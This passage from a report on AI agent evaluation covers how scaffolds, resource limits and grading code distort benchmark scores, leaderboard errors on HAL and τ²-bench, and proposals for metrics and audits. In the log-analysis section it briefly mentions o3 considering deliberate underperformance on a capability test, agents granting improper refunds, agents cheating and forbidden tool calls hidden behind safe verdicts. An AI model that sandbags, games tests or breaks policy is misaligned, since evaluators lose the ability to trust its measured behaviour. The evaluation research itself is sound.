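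Counting failure modes doesn't show how much each one matters. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* compared successful and failed attempts and found that failures in checking the result were strongly associated with failing the task. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that the labels can also be wrong, since a language model assigned them. Some failures match no single MAST mode. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, agents estimating a probability settled on a midpoint. In another case from the same paper, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, so exchanging messages made the answer worse.

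Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not eliminate these failures, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). Better models may still reduce them. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* compared three models and found that Gemini 3 Flash had the fewest failures and higher accuracy.

A team can also communicate well and still be a poor use of resources. *ToMAS* cites several comparisons in which simpler systems generally matched or beat teams of agents on the same budget. To judge whether the messages justify the tokens they use, an evaluator should therefore compare the team with a single agent that has the same information and token limit.

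## How the test setup changes the scores

Comparing two agents is fair only if both run under the same conditions. But evaluators use different scaffolds, step limits, computers and versions of the grading code, and leaderboards then list the results under the model's name.

### Scaffolds

On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites these figures and notes that papers often present gains of two to four points between models as meaningful progress.

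Larger scaffolds aren't necessarily better. Guo and colleagues report that a scaffold of about 100 lines of code reached 76.8 percent with Claude Opus 4.5, while the much more complex OpenHands reached 77.6 percent. A scaffold may also score low only because it was badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite one that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a full one. In their own tests of coding agents, no scaffold led consistently, and switching scaffolds changed the results of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one.

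Sometimes the scaffold mainly affects how many tokens an agent uses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. Of the three models tested, only Inkling had scores that clearly differed between scaffolds, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one than in the other two.

How much the scaffold changes model rankings depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, although the second estimate is very uncertain (0.00 to 0.58). The best scaffold can also differ between models, so testing them all in one scaffold can favor some over others. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks.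 Choosing a scaffold for each model instead of one for all raised the share of new tasks with full marks in all 20 repetitions of the test.

A scaffold can also hide differences between models by making the hard decisions for them. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), models tied when the scaffold made every critical decision, such as whether to retry after a fault, and differed when they had to do everything themselves. If an airline's scaffold checked the booking number before every refund, a model that tends to skip that check would score as well as one that doesn't.

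### Limits and hardware

An agent that works slowly can fail a task because it reaches a step limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports how well the company's models wrote attacks for recently discovered browser flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent, a sevenfold difference. According to a footnote, the lower score is an artifact of a 300-turn limit, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.5 percent when it ran into fewer limits. Compared with that figure, Astra's score is about three times as high.

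Computing resources affect coding agents' scores because the agents install software and run programs during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6 percent of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing cluster. Anthropic's cluster stopped any attempt that exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory for that task, even briefly, while the leaderboard's provider tolerated short peaks.

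Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, in the same scaffold and on the same tasks, under six resource setups, ranging from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit. The success rate was six points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure errors from 5.8 to 2.1 percent but did not significantly change the success rate, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost four, because the extra memory let the agent solve tasks in ways that were impossible before.

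The limits also favor some approaches over others. On one statistics task, some models first installed many software packages. Under tight limits, they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while models that wrote the mathematics from scratch could still succeed.

These effects are as large as many gaps between leading models. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the benchmark. Anthropic advises skepticism about gaps below three points unless the setups are documented and matched. That threshold is a rule of thumb, since scores varied by just under two points across moderate setups and by six at the extremes. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Hardware differences add to the variation between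 identical runs, which Bjarnason and colleagues put at 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Infrastructure problems can also remove tasks from a test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. A score of 70 percent on 477 tasks could be anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 percent on all 500.

### Attempts that were never graded

Evaluation code can change a score even if the agent's work stays the same. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed results from the published records of two public leaderboards, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and the τ²-bench leaderboard, without running any agents. Liu found four errors, none of which had produced an implausible number.

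The largest error on HAL involved two scaffolds on τ-bench's airline tasks. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, while Generalist is HAL's general-purpose scaffold. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling across nine models. A reader could easily conclude from this gap that a general-purpose agent is much worse at customer service.

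τ-bench computes a score only if the conversation formally ends, either because the agent transfers the customer to a person or because the simulated user replies with a stop signal. Generalist finishes by sending the customer one closing message. When Generalist hadn't already transferred the customer, the simulated user usually didn't answer that message with the stop signal, so the grader never ran and HAL stored the attempt as a failure. HAL graded 98 percent of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51 percent of Generalist's.

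Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's grading rule to the missing attempts. Generalist's success rate rose from 30 to 43 percent, which closed the overall gap. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all attempts graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
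| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The scaffolds tie only on average, and Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points but by 11 with o3, which has only 40 Generalist attempts. Most of the recovered passes come from tasks that only require reading the database. τ-bench passes these whenever the database is unchanged, so some may reflect the do-nothing weakness described earlier. That weakness benefits both scaffolds, but it makes 43 percent a poor estimate of how often the agent helped the customer. On tasks that require a change, the rise was smaller, from 28 to 33 percent, but the evidence is stronger because the agent had made the required change in all 23 recovered passes.

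### Doubled costs and borrowed actions

HAL's cost figures had a different fault. An agent's call to a model passes through several layers of software, and HAL's logging tool can record the same call in two of them. HAL added up both records. This exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of the 134 runs with logs, while 46 had the correct figure. HAL lists a cost of $149.98 for one Claude Opus 4.1 run that actually cost $74.99.

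Doubling every cost would leave the agents' relative costs unchanged, but the error affects only some of them, so it can change which agents appear on the accuracy-cost frontier. It can't explain the largest cost differences on HAL, such as the ninefold gap between two similarly accurate web agents. Even if HAL had doubled only the more expensive agent's cost, that agent would still have cost more than four times as much as the other.

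The third error affects anyone who studies agents' recorded actions. To find the correct final state, τ-bench's grader carries out the reference actions in the same environment the agent used. The environment adds them to the agent's list of actions, and HAL published this list as the agent's own record. Liu found the grader's actions in 68 percent of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools at all, yet the record showed the full correct solution. A researcher who counted steps or trained a model on these records would be including the grader's actions with the agent's.

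### New grading code, old attempts

Benchmark maintainers improve their graders while old scores remain on the leaderboard. Applying the new grader to saved attempts should make the scores comparable again, but this can introduce errors of its own. Liu examined three cases in τ²-bench:

| Tasks | What changed | Effect of re-grading |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Corrected grading code, with a warning that scores were not comparable | 4 of 136 pairs of submissions swapped order, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
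| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks, without such a warning | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, and models' scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points |
| Telecom | The re-grading program misidentified four files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking change was a legitimate correction, so a shift in rank doesn't necessarily mean something went wrong. The telecom result, however, was an error. Some of the saved attempts came from a setup in which the agent works alone and controls the customer's phone. The program identified this setup by the agent's name, but four files used a slightly different name. For those files, it rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools, and the replayed actions that needed them failed. The program gave warnings about individual calls but still produced a score, which in one case fell from 99 percent to 17 percent.

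### What the maintainers corrected

Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7, a maintainer replied that the HAL team had reproduced all three. The leaderboard now carries notes that some costs are too high, that Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds, and that users should remove the reference actions from the records.

As of November 3, HAL had not recalculated the costs or corrected the archived records, and people who had downloaded the records earlier would not see the notes. The maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom error was still waiting for approval.

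HAL confirmed its three errors, so they are hard to dispute. Liu's audit also needed a correction, because an early version searched for the grader's actions only at the end of each record and missed 73 Generalist attempts that HAL had graded. Two leaderboards are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but Liu expects more of them because other benchmarks also grade only after a conversation ends, log calls in layers and revise their graders.

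### Scores from different announcements

Buyers face a similar problem when they compare scores from the announcements of new models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined four releases from early September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and concluded that their comparison tables combine results from different setups. The developers' own pages largely support this. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, OpenAI's page and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* give very different scores for the same two models:

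| Model | OpenAI's page | Meta's page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1 | 46.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4 | not listed |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | not listed | 49.6 |

Muse Spark 1.3's published score is eight points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but comparing each model with Claude Opus 5 suggests the opposite ranking. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5 by 14.5 points in OpenAI's table, while Muse Spark 1.3 scores slightly below Claude Opus 5 in Meta's. Neither page explains why the scores differ so much, so the published figures don't show which of the two new models is better at these tasks.

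On the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4 in Anthropic's announcement, according to Marie, but 70.2 on OpenAI's page and 68.3 on Meta's. The scores differ partly because OpenAI used only the tasks that work offline and, according to its footnote, Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading. The scoring method also changes the ranking within Meta's table, where Claude Opus 5 leads Muse Spark 1.3 by 68.3 to 66.9 with partial credit but trails by 31.4 to 32.0 without it.

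Marie writes that OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 row repeats four scores from Anthropic's announcement, but two of them now differ slightly on OpenAI's page (44.5 and 52.6 instead of 42.0 and 52.3), perhaps because OpenAI updated them. Either way, developers openly reuse scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies or from public leaderboards. Reuse saves money and avoids testing a rival in an unfamiliar setup, but the new model may get the newest scaffold and the best settings while its rivals keep their old scores.

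The clearest measurement of a setup's effect in this release comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI's table lists 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ran Astra with code that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the same model scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it selects. The higher-scoring setup also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

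OpenAI says in a footnote that the changes better match real use and don't target the benchmark. That is a reasonable argument for buyers who will use the same settings, but it doesn't justify comparing 99.9 percent with a rival's score from the standard setup. OpenAI knew how much the settings mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about GPT-5.6 Sol.

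### Cheap checks

The evaluation code already had the information needed to reveal most of the errors that Liu's audit found. Liu recommends publishing the graded fraction, the share of attempts that reached the grader, beside every score. Readers who saw "30 percent, with 51 percent graded" would have had reason to doubt Generalist's score. Dropping the ungraded attempts would have inflated that score to about 59 percent (0.30 ÷ 0.51), well above the 43 percent that Liu found by grading every attempt.

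Liu proposes calculating costs by counting each model response once, and publishing the ratio of the raw total to the corrected total. A ratio of exactly two would indicate that responses were counted twice. Each logged action should also be labeled as coming from the agent, the simulated user or the grader.

Every score should be reported with the grader and task versions. After a re-grade, the maintainers should publish which verdicts changed. The grading program should stop if too many replayed tool calls return results that differ from the original record. This check would have caught the telecom error. The fraction of attempts graded would not have revealed it, because the program did grade those attempts. τ²-bench already publishes before-and-after scores for its banking tasks and now keeps results from its new major version on a separate page.

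A description of the test setup should list the hardware separately. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two amounts of memory for each task: the amount guaranteed to the agent and a higher limit at which the system stops the agent. The gap should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than would be expected by chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

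Corrections also have to reach people who use copies of the data. Liu suggests including in each archive a machine-readable list of known errors, the records they affect and the rule for correcting them, so that an analysis program can apply the corrections automatically.

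## Which measures should be standard

When records are correct, evaluators still disagree about which measures a leaderboard should report and who should check them. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found no clear standards even for the scripts that run agent evaluations.

### One headline figure or a profile

Leaderboards usually rank agents by completion rate alone. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, for example, ranks coding agents by pass@1, with GPT-6 Astra first at 47.6 percent and Muse Wonder second at 43.6 percent. A single figure is easy to compare, gives developers a clear target, and makes it harder for them to advertise whichever measure suits them. If 15 equally good models took 12 unrelated tests, each would have a 56 percent chance of coming first on at least one by luck.

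Rabanser and colleagues want evaluators to publish a profile of reliability measures alongside accuracy. One objection they answer is that enough capability makes separate reliability measures redundant, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. They accept this for perfect agents, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that evaluators keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve. While agents remain imperfect, two with the same accuracy can differ in how manageable their failures are. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its developer can study those tasks and a company can avoid giving them to it.

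A consistency score adds little when the completion rate is near 100 percent. Under the outcome consistency formula given earlier, an agent that passes 99 percent of attempts can't score below 0.96, while one that passes 70 percent can score anywhere from 0.16 to 1. A robustness score is still informative at high completion rates, because an agent that passes 99 percent of attempts in the original test could have any pass rate when conditions change.

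The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that returns the same ideas every time isn't much use. Training an agent for consistency could also discourage it from trying new strategies. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight the measures to suit their purpose, or leave some out.

A company choosing an agent can weight the measures to suit its needs, but an overall score is less useful as a common standard because the weights can decide which agent ranks first. Suppose one agent scores 0.90 for consistency and 0.70 for predictability, another scores 0.70 and 0.95, and both score 0.80 for robustness. With equal weights, the second agent leads by 0.82 to 0.80. If consistency counts double, the first leads by 0.83 to 0.79. It therefore makes more sense to standardize the individual measures and let buyers choose the weights.

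Safety should be reported separately from the overall score. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of the violations, with a low-severity violation counting as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1 percent of tasks scores 0.99. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts of the overall score, those violations would lower the total by only 0.0025, which is why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of that score. But the safety score also averages over severity, so an agent with low-severity violations on 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99 too. A profile should therefore also list the number of severe violations.

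### Grading the result or the path as well

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that evaluators usually grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, so that valid but unexpected approaches still pass. Grading outcomes also takes less work, because nobody has to read long transcripts.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for examining the path an agent takes to its result. They reason that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave later, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the scaffold, the environment or the model's abilities. In their view, the objection that "a win is a win" confuses evaluation with deployment. They also doubt that better benchmark design would make logs unnecessary, since designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent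 will find.

The evidence comes from 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but when simulated customers pressed for exceptions to the policy, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The models are old, and the comparison covers only 13 tasks. A check of the final database could also catch an improper refund, but the logs show why the agent failed, while pass^5 counts all failures the same way.

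Evaluators can also use logs to find faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Removing those tasks raised the models' average pass^5 from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, which implies an average of only 1.6 percent on the faulty ones. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were less likely to find faulty tasks that agents passed when they should have failed.

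Some behavior can't be detected from the outcome. In a case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities and then answered honestly. Graders also miss behavior when they don't check the evidence of it. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reanalyzed published records from a study of tool safety and found that 20.6 percent of the agent responses certified as safe came with forbidden tool calls.

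Reading logs at scale usually requires an LLM judge, which brings back the errors and costs of judging. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behavior is easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than extra runs. The judge still needs checking, given how many false alarms AI auditors raise. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing its labels with people's on transcripts that weren't used to write the rubric. Which errors matter most depends on the judge's purpose. If it is used to find deleted databases, people can review every case it flags, so the main danger is a missed case. To estimate how often agents cheat, the evaluator needs to know both how often the judge misses cheating and how often it flags cheating that didn't happen.

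Evaluators can avoid much of the dispute by checking whether an agent followed the rules instead of whether it took particular steps. For example, an airline agent may look up a booking in any way that works, but it must check that the policy allows a refund before issuing one. A leaderboard could still measure success by outcome and separately report rule violations, such as skipped checks and forbidden changes. The exact order of steps would then matter only to people diagnosing a failure or auditing a decision.

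### pass@1, pass@k or pass^k

Each way of summarizing repeated attempts has its supporters. Snorkel AI ranks by pass@1, research on code generation made pass@k common, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service. The best choice depends mainly on what happens after a failure:

| After a failure | Example | Suitable headline |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable check catches it, and retrying does no harm | a proof that a program can verify | pass@k, with the cost of k attempts |
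| A person catches it and takes over | a draft that an editor reads | pass@1, with the time spent on review |
| Nobody catches it, but it does little harm | suggested labels for photos | pass@1 |
| It takes effect at once and is costly to undo | a refund to the wrong card | pass^k, with a count of severe errors |

A headline pass@k score is misleading unless users can check results about as well as the benchmark does. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, which gives it a pass@10 of 89 percent. If the user's check accepts every correct result but also 10 percent of wrong ones, and the agent delivers the first result that passes within ten attempts, the user receives a correct result only 69 percent of the time. Even unlimited retries would raise this only to 71 percent, because some wrong results would still pass the check first.

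The difficulty with pass^k is choosing k. An agent with a 99 percent chance of passing each attempt has a pass^8 of 92 percent and a pass^100 of 37 percent. If leaderboards don't fix k, developers can choose a small one. Even with a fixed k, pass^k describes repeated attempts at one task, so it doesn't measure how many different customers an agent will fail.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should be higher for agents that work with less human supervision. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant for someone who reviews its work, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system.

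If leaderboards publish the number of attempts and successes for each task, readers can calculate pass@1, as well as pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of attempts. Readers can then use the measure that fits their needs, and the headline metric can be the one that suits the most common use of that kind of agent.

### One scaffold for all models or the best for each

The argument for a common scaffold is that a comparison should change one thing at a time. When Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), they looked for earlier results on its nine benchmarks. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of the models on their list in the same scaffold, so most published scores weren't directly comparable.

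Guo and colleagues argue that performance comes from the pairing of model and scaffold. If so, no scaffold is neutral. They also describe a trend toward training models and scaffolds together, which may mean that a model does best in the scaffold its developer built. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that developers' training has lowered performance in open-source scaffolds.

HAL's results show how much a common scaffold can understate what a model can do. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and HAL tested models on it with a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.1 has the best score with that scaffold on HAL's front page, at 51.1 percent. According to *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*, days after HAL published a CORE-Bench result for Claude Opus 4.5, the researcher Nicholas Carlini contacted the team and shared a scaffold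 that uses Claude Code. Opus 4.5 did far better with that scaffold, and in December 2025 Kapoor and colleagues declared the benchmark solved.

The scaffold wasn't the only cause, since manual grading raised the new combination's score from 77.8 percent under the automatic grader to 95.5 percent. Still, anyone who relied on the CORE-Agent results would have thought agents were much further from doing this work.

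Testing each model in its best scaffold requires someone to search for that scaffold, and a developer will probably search harder for its own model than for a rival's. If it tries ten scaffolds on the test tasks and reports the highest score, some of the gain will be luck. To avoid this, the developer can choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure the score on another. But when Kapoor and colleagues reviewed agent benchmarks in 2024, most had no suitable set of held-out tasks.

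The right choice of scaffold depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who wants to know if a new model is better than its predecessor should keep the scaffold the same. A buyer wants the best product available at a given price, and a safety evaluator needs to know what a model can do when used skillfully, so both need the best scaffold for each model. A leaderboard with enough resources should publish results for both a shared scaffold and the best scaffold for each model, with the same budget for every model. Otherwise it should at least rank named combinations of model and scaffold rather than models alone.

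### Who should check the scores

HAL was an attempt to give this job to an independent group. It was meant to run every agent with shared evaluation code, show cost beside accuracy and release the logs. The first 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. In their October 2025 paper, Kapoor and colleagues planned to maintain and expand HAL over the next two years. They have since stopped adding new models to work on measuring reliability, and Liu reports that the HAL code repository was archived in July 2026. Independent checking therefore needs lasting funding and staff as well as good software.

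A successful central leaderboard would also have a lot of influence. Liu cites an October 2026 survey in which members of the HAL group warn that a widely used framework concentrates influence in its default metrics. An error in shared code also spreads to the evaluations that use it. For example, HAL's standardized cost column was wrong for many of the agents it covered.

Under other proposals, the people who produce scores would publish more evidence. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist gives benchmark designers guidelines for setting up tasks and deciding what counts as success, which can prevent many faults before anyone runs an agent. But Liu notes that a benchmark could satisfy the checklist while its leaderboard contained every error found on HAL and τ²-bench, because those errors arose later, when code graded, logged or re-graded the attempts.

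Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for published scores. The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what its maintainers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a separate score for any cleaner subset of tasks. Ganhotra wants the same evidence for companies' internal benchmarks. The rule matters because buyers use these scores. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine factor in choosing a model.

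An audit trail for the benchmark doesn't record what happened in a particular test. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models. None listed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the headline score. Most dropped these runs without showing a count, and others included them in the score without saying so.

The rules for calculating a score can affect it as much as the agent does. When Masters and colleagues re-graded saved outputs from τ-bench, whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher depended on the grader. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, the pass rate was 34.2 percent under one definition of success and 13.3 percent under another.

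One proposal is that researchers publish a "rollout card" with each result. The card would contain the full record of every attempt, the rule used to turn those records into a score, and a list of what the score leaves out. Other researchers could then apply a different rule without paying for new runs. Kirgis and colleagues similarly think companies should release logs by default when they announce a model.

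Full logs can reveal benchmark answers, trade secrets and personal data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators restricted access to the rest. HAL encrypts its logs, which helps keep automated scrapers from collecting the answers. Anyone can decrypt the logs with a script from HAL's website, so audits are still possible, but this approach wouldn't protect a company's secrets.

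Published evidence is also useful only if someone examines it. HAL had released its logs, but an outsider had to recalculate the scores to find the errors, and the archived records still contained them in November 2026. Liu adds that rerunning released code reproduces its errors. An audit requirement should therefore name an independent person or group to recalculate a sample of the results, preferably with separately written code.

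### What is binding and what is advice

These proposals are all voluntary for developers, and so is most official guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, is not a regulator. Its AI Risk Management Framework advises organizations to measure and document how their systems perform, but sets no required completion rate for agents. The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests models and publishes tools such as Inspect, open-source software for running evaluations. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), whose lead author works at the institute, offers practical advice, such as defining the purpose of an analysis first. In one example, it uses logs from 40 cybersecurity puzzles to check that the evaluation worked as intended.

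ISO and IEC publish international standards, but companies have to follow them only when a law or contract requires it. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for managing AI, covers a company's procedures and doesn't confirm an agent's score. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, sets rules for the companies that submit results to it.

Setting standards for agents is hard partly because experts haven't agreed on basic terms. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Belle and Dzombak, 2026) describes an October workshop where people from government, universities, civil society and industry were still discussing a shared definition of agentic AI and standardized ways to evaluate it. Lassiter and Bent found no standardized collection of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics, so they built a public one, though its use is voluntary.

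A company can hold its own agents to a measure without waiting for it to become standard. Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to real work, much as an aircraft must be certified before it enters service. The company could also write these minimums into its contract with the agent's supplier. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that once test results decide whether a system is deployed, the tests, thresholds and grading code become evidence of compliance, and auditors need to be able to examine them.

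Verifying that an agent meets a strict threshold takes many test attempts. Suppose an airline requires that its agent make a severe error in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. Five runs of the 26 sound τ-bench tasks would give 130 attempts. Even if none had a severe error, the true rate could be as high as 2.3 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the airline would need about 3,000 attempts without a severe error, and more if many of them repeated the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers could optimize for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, so an agent that meets the threshold still needs monitoring once it is in use.
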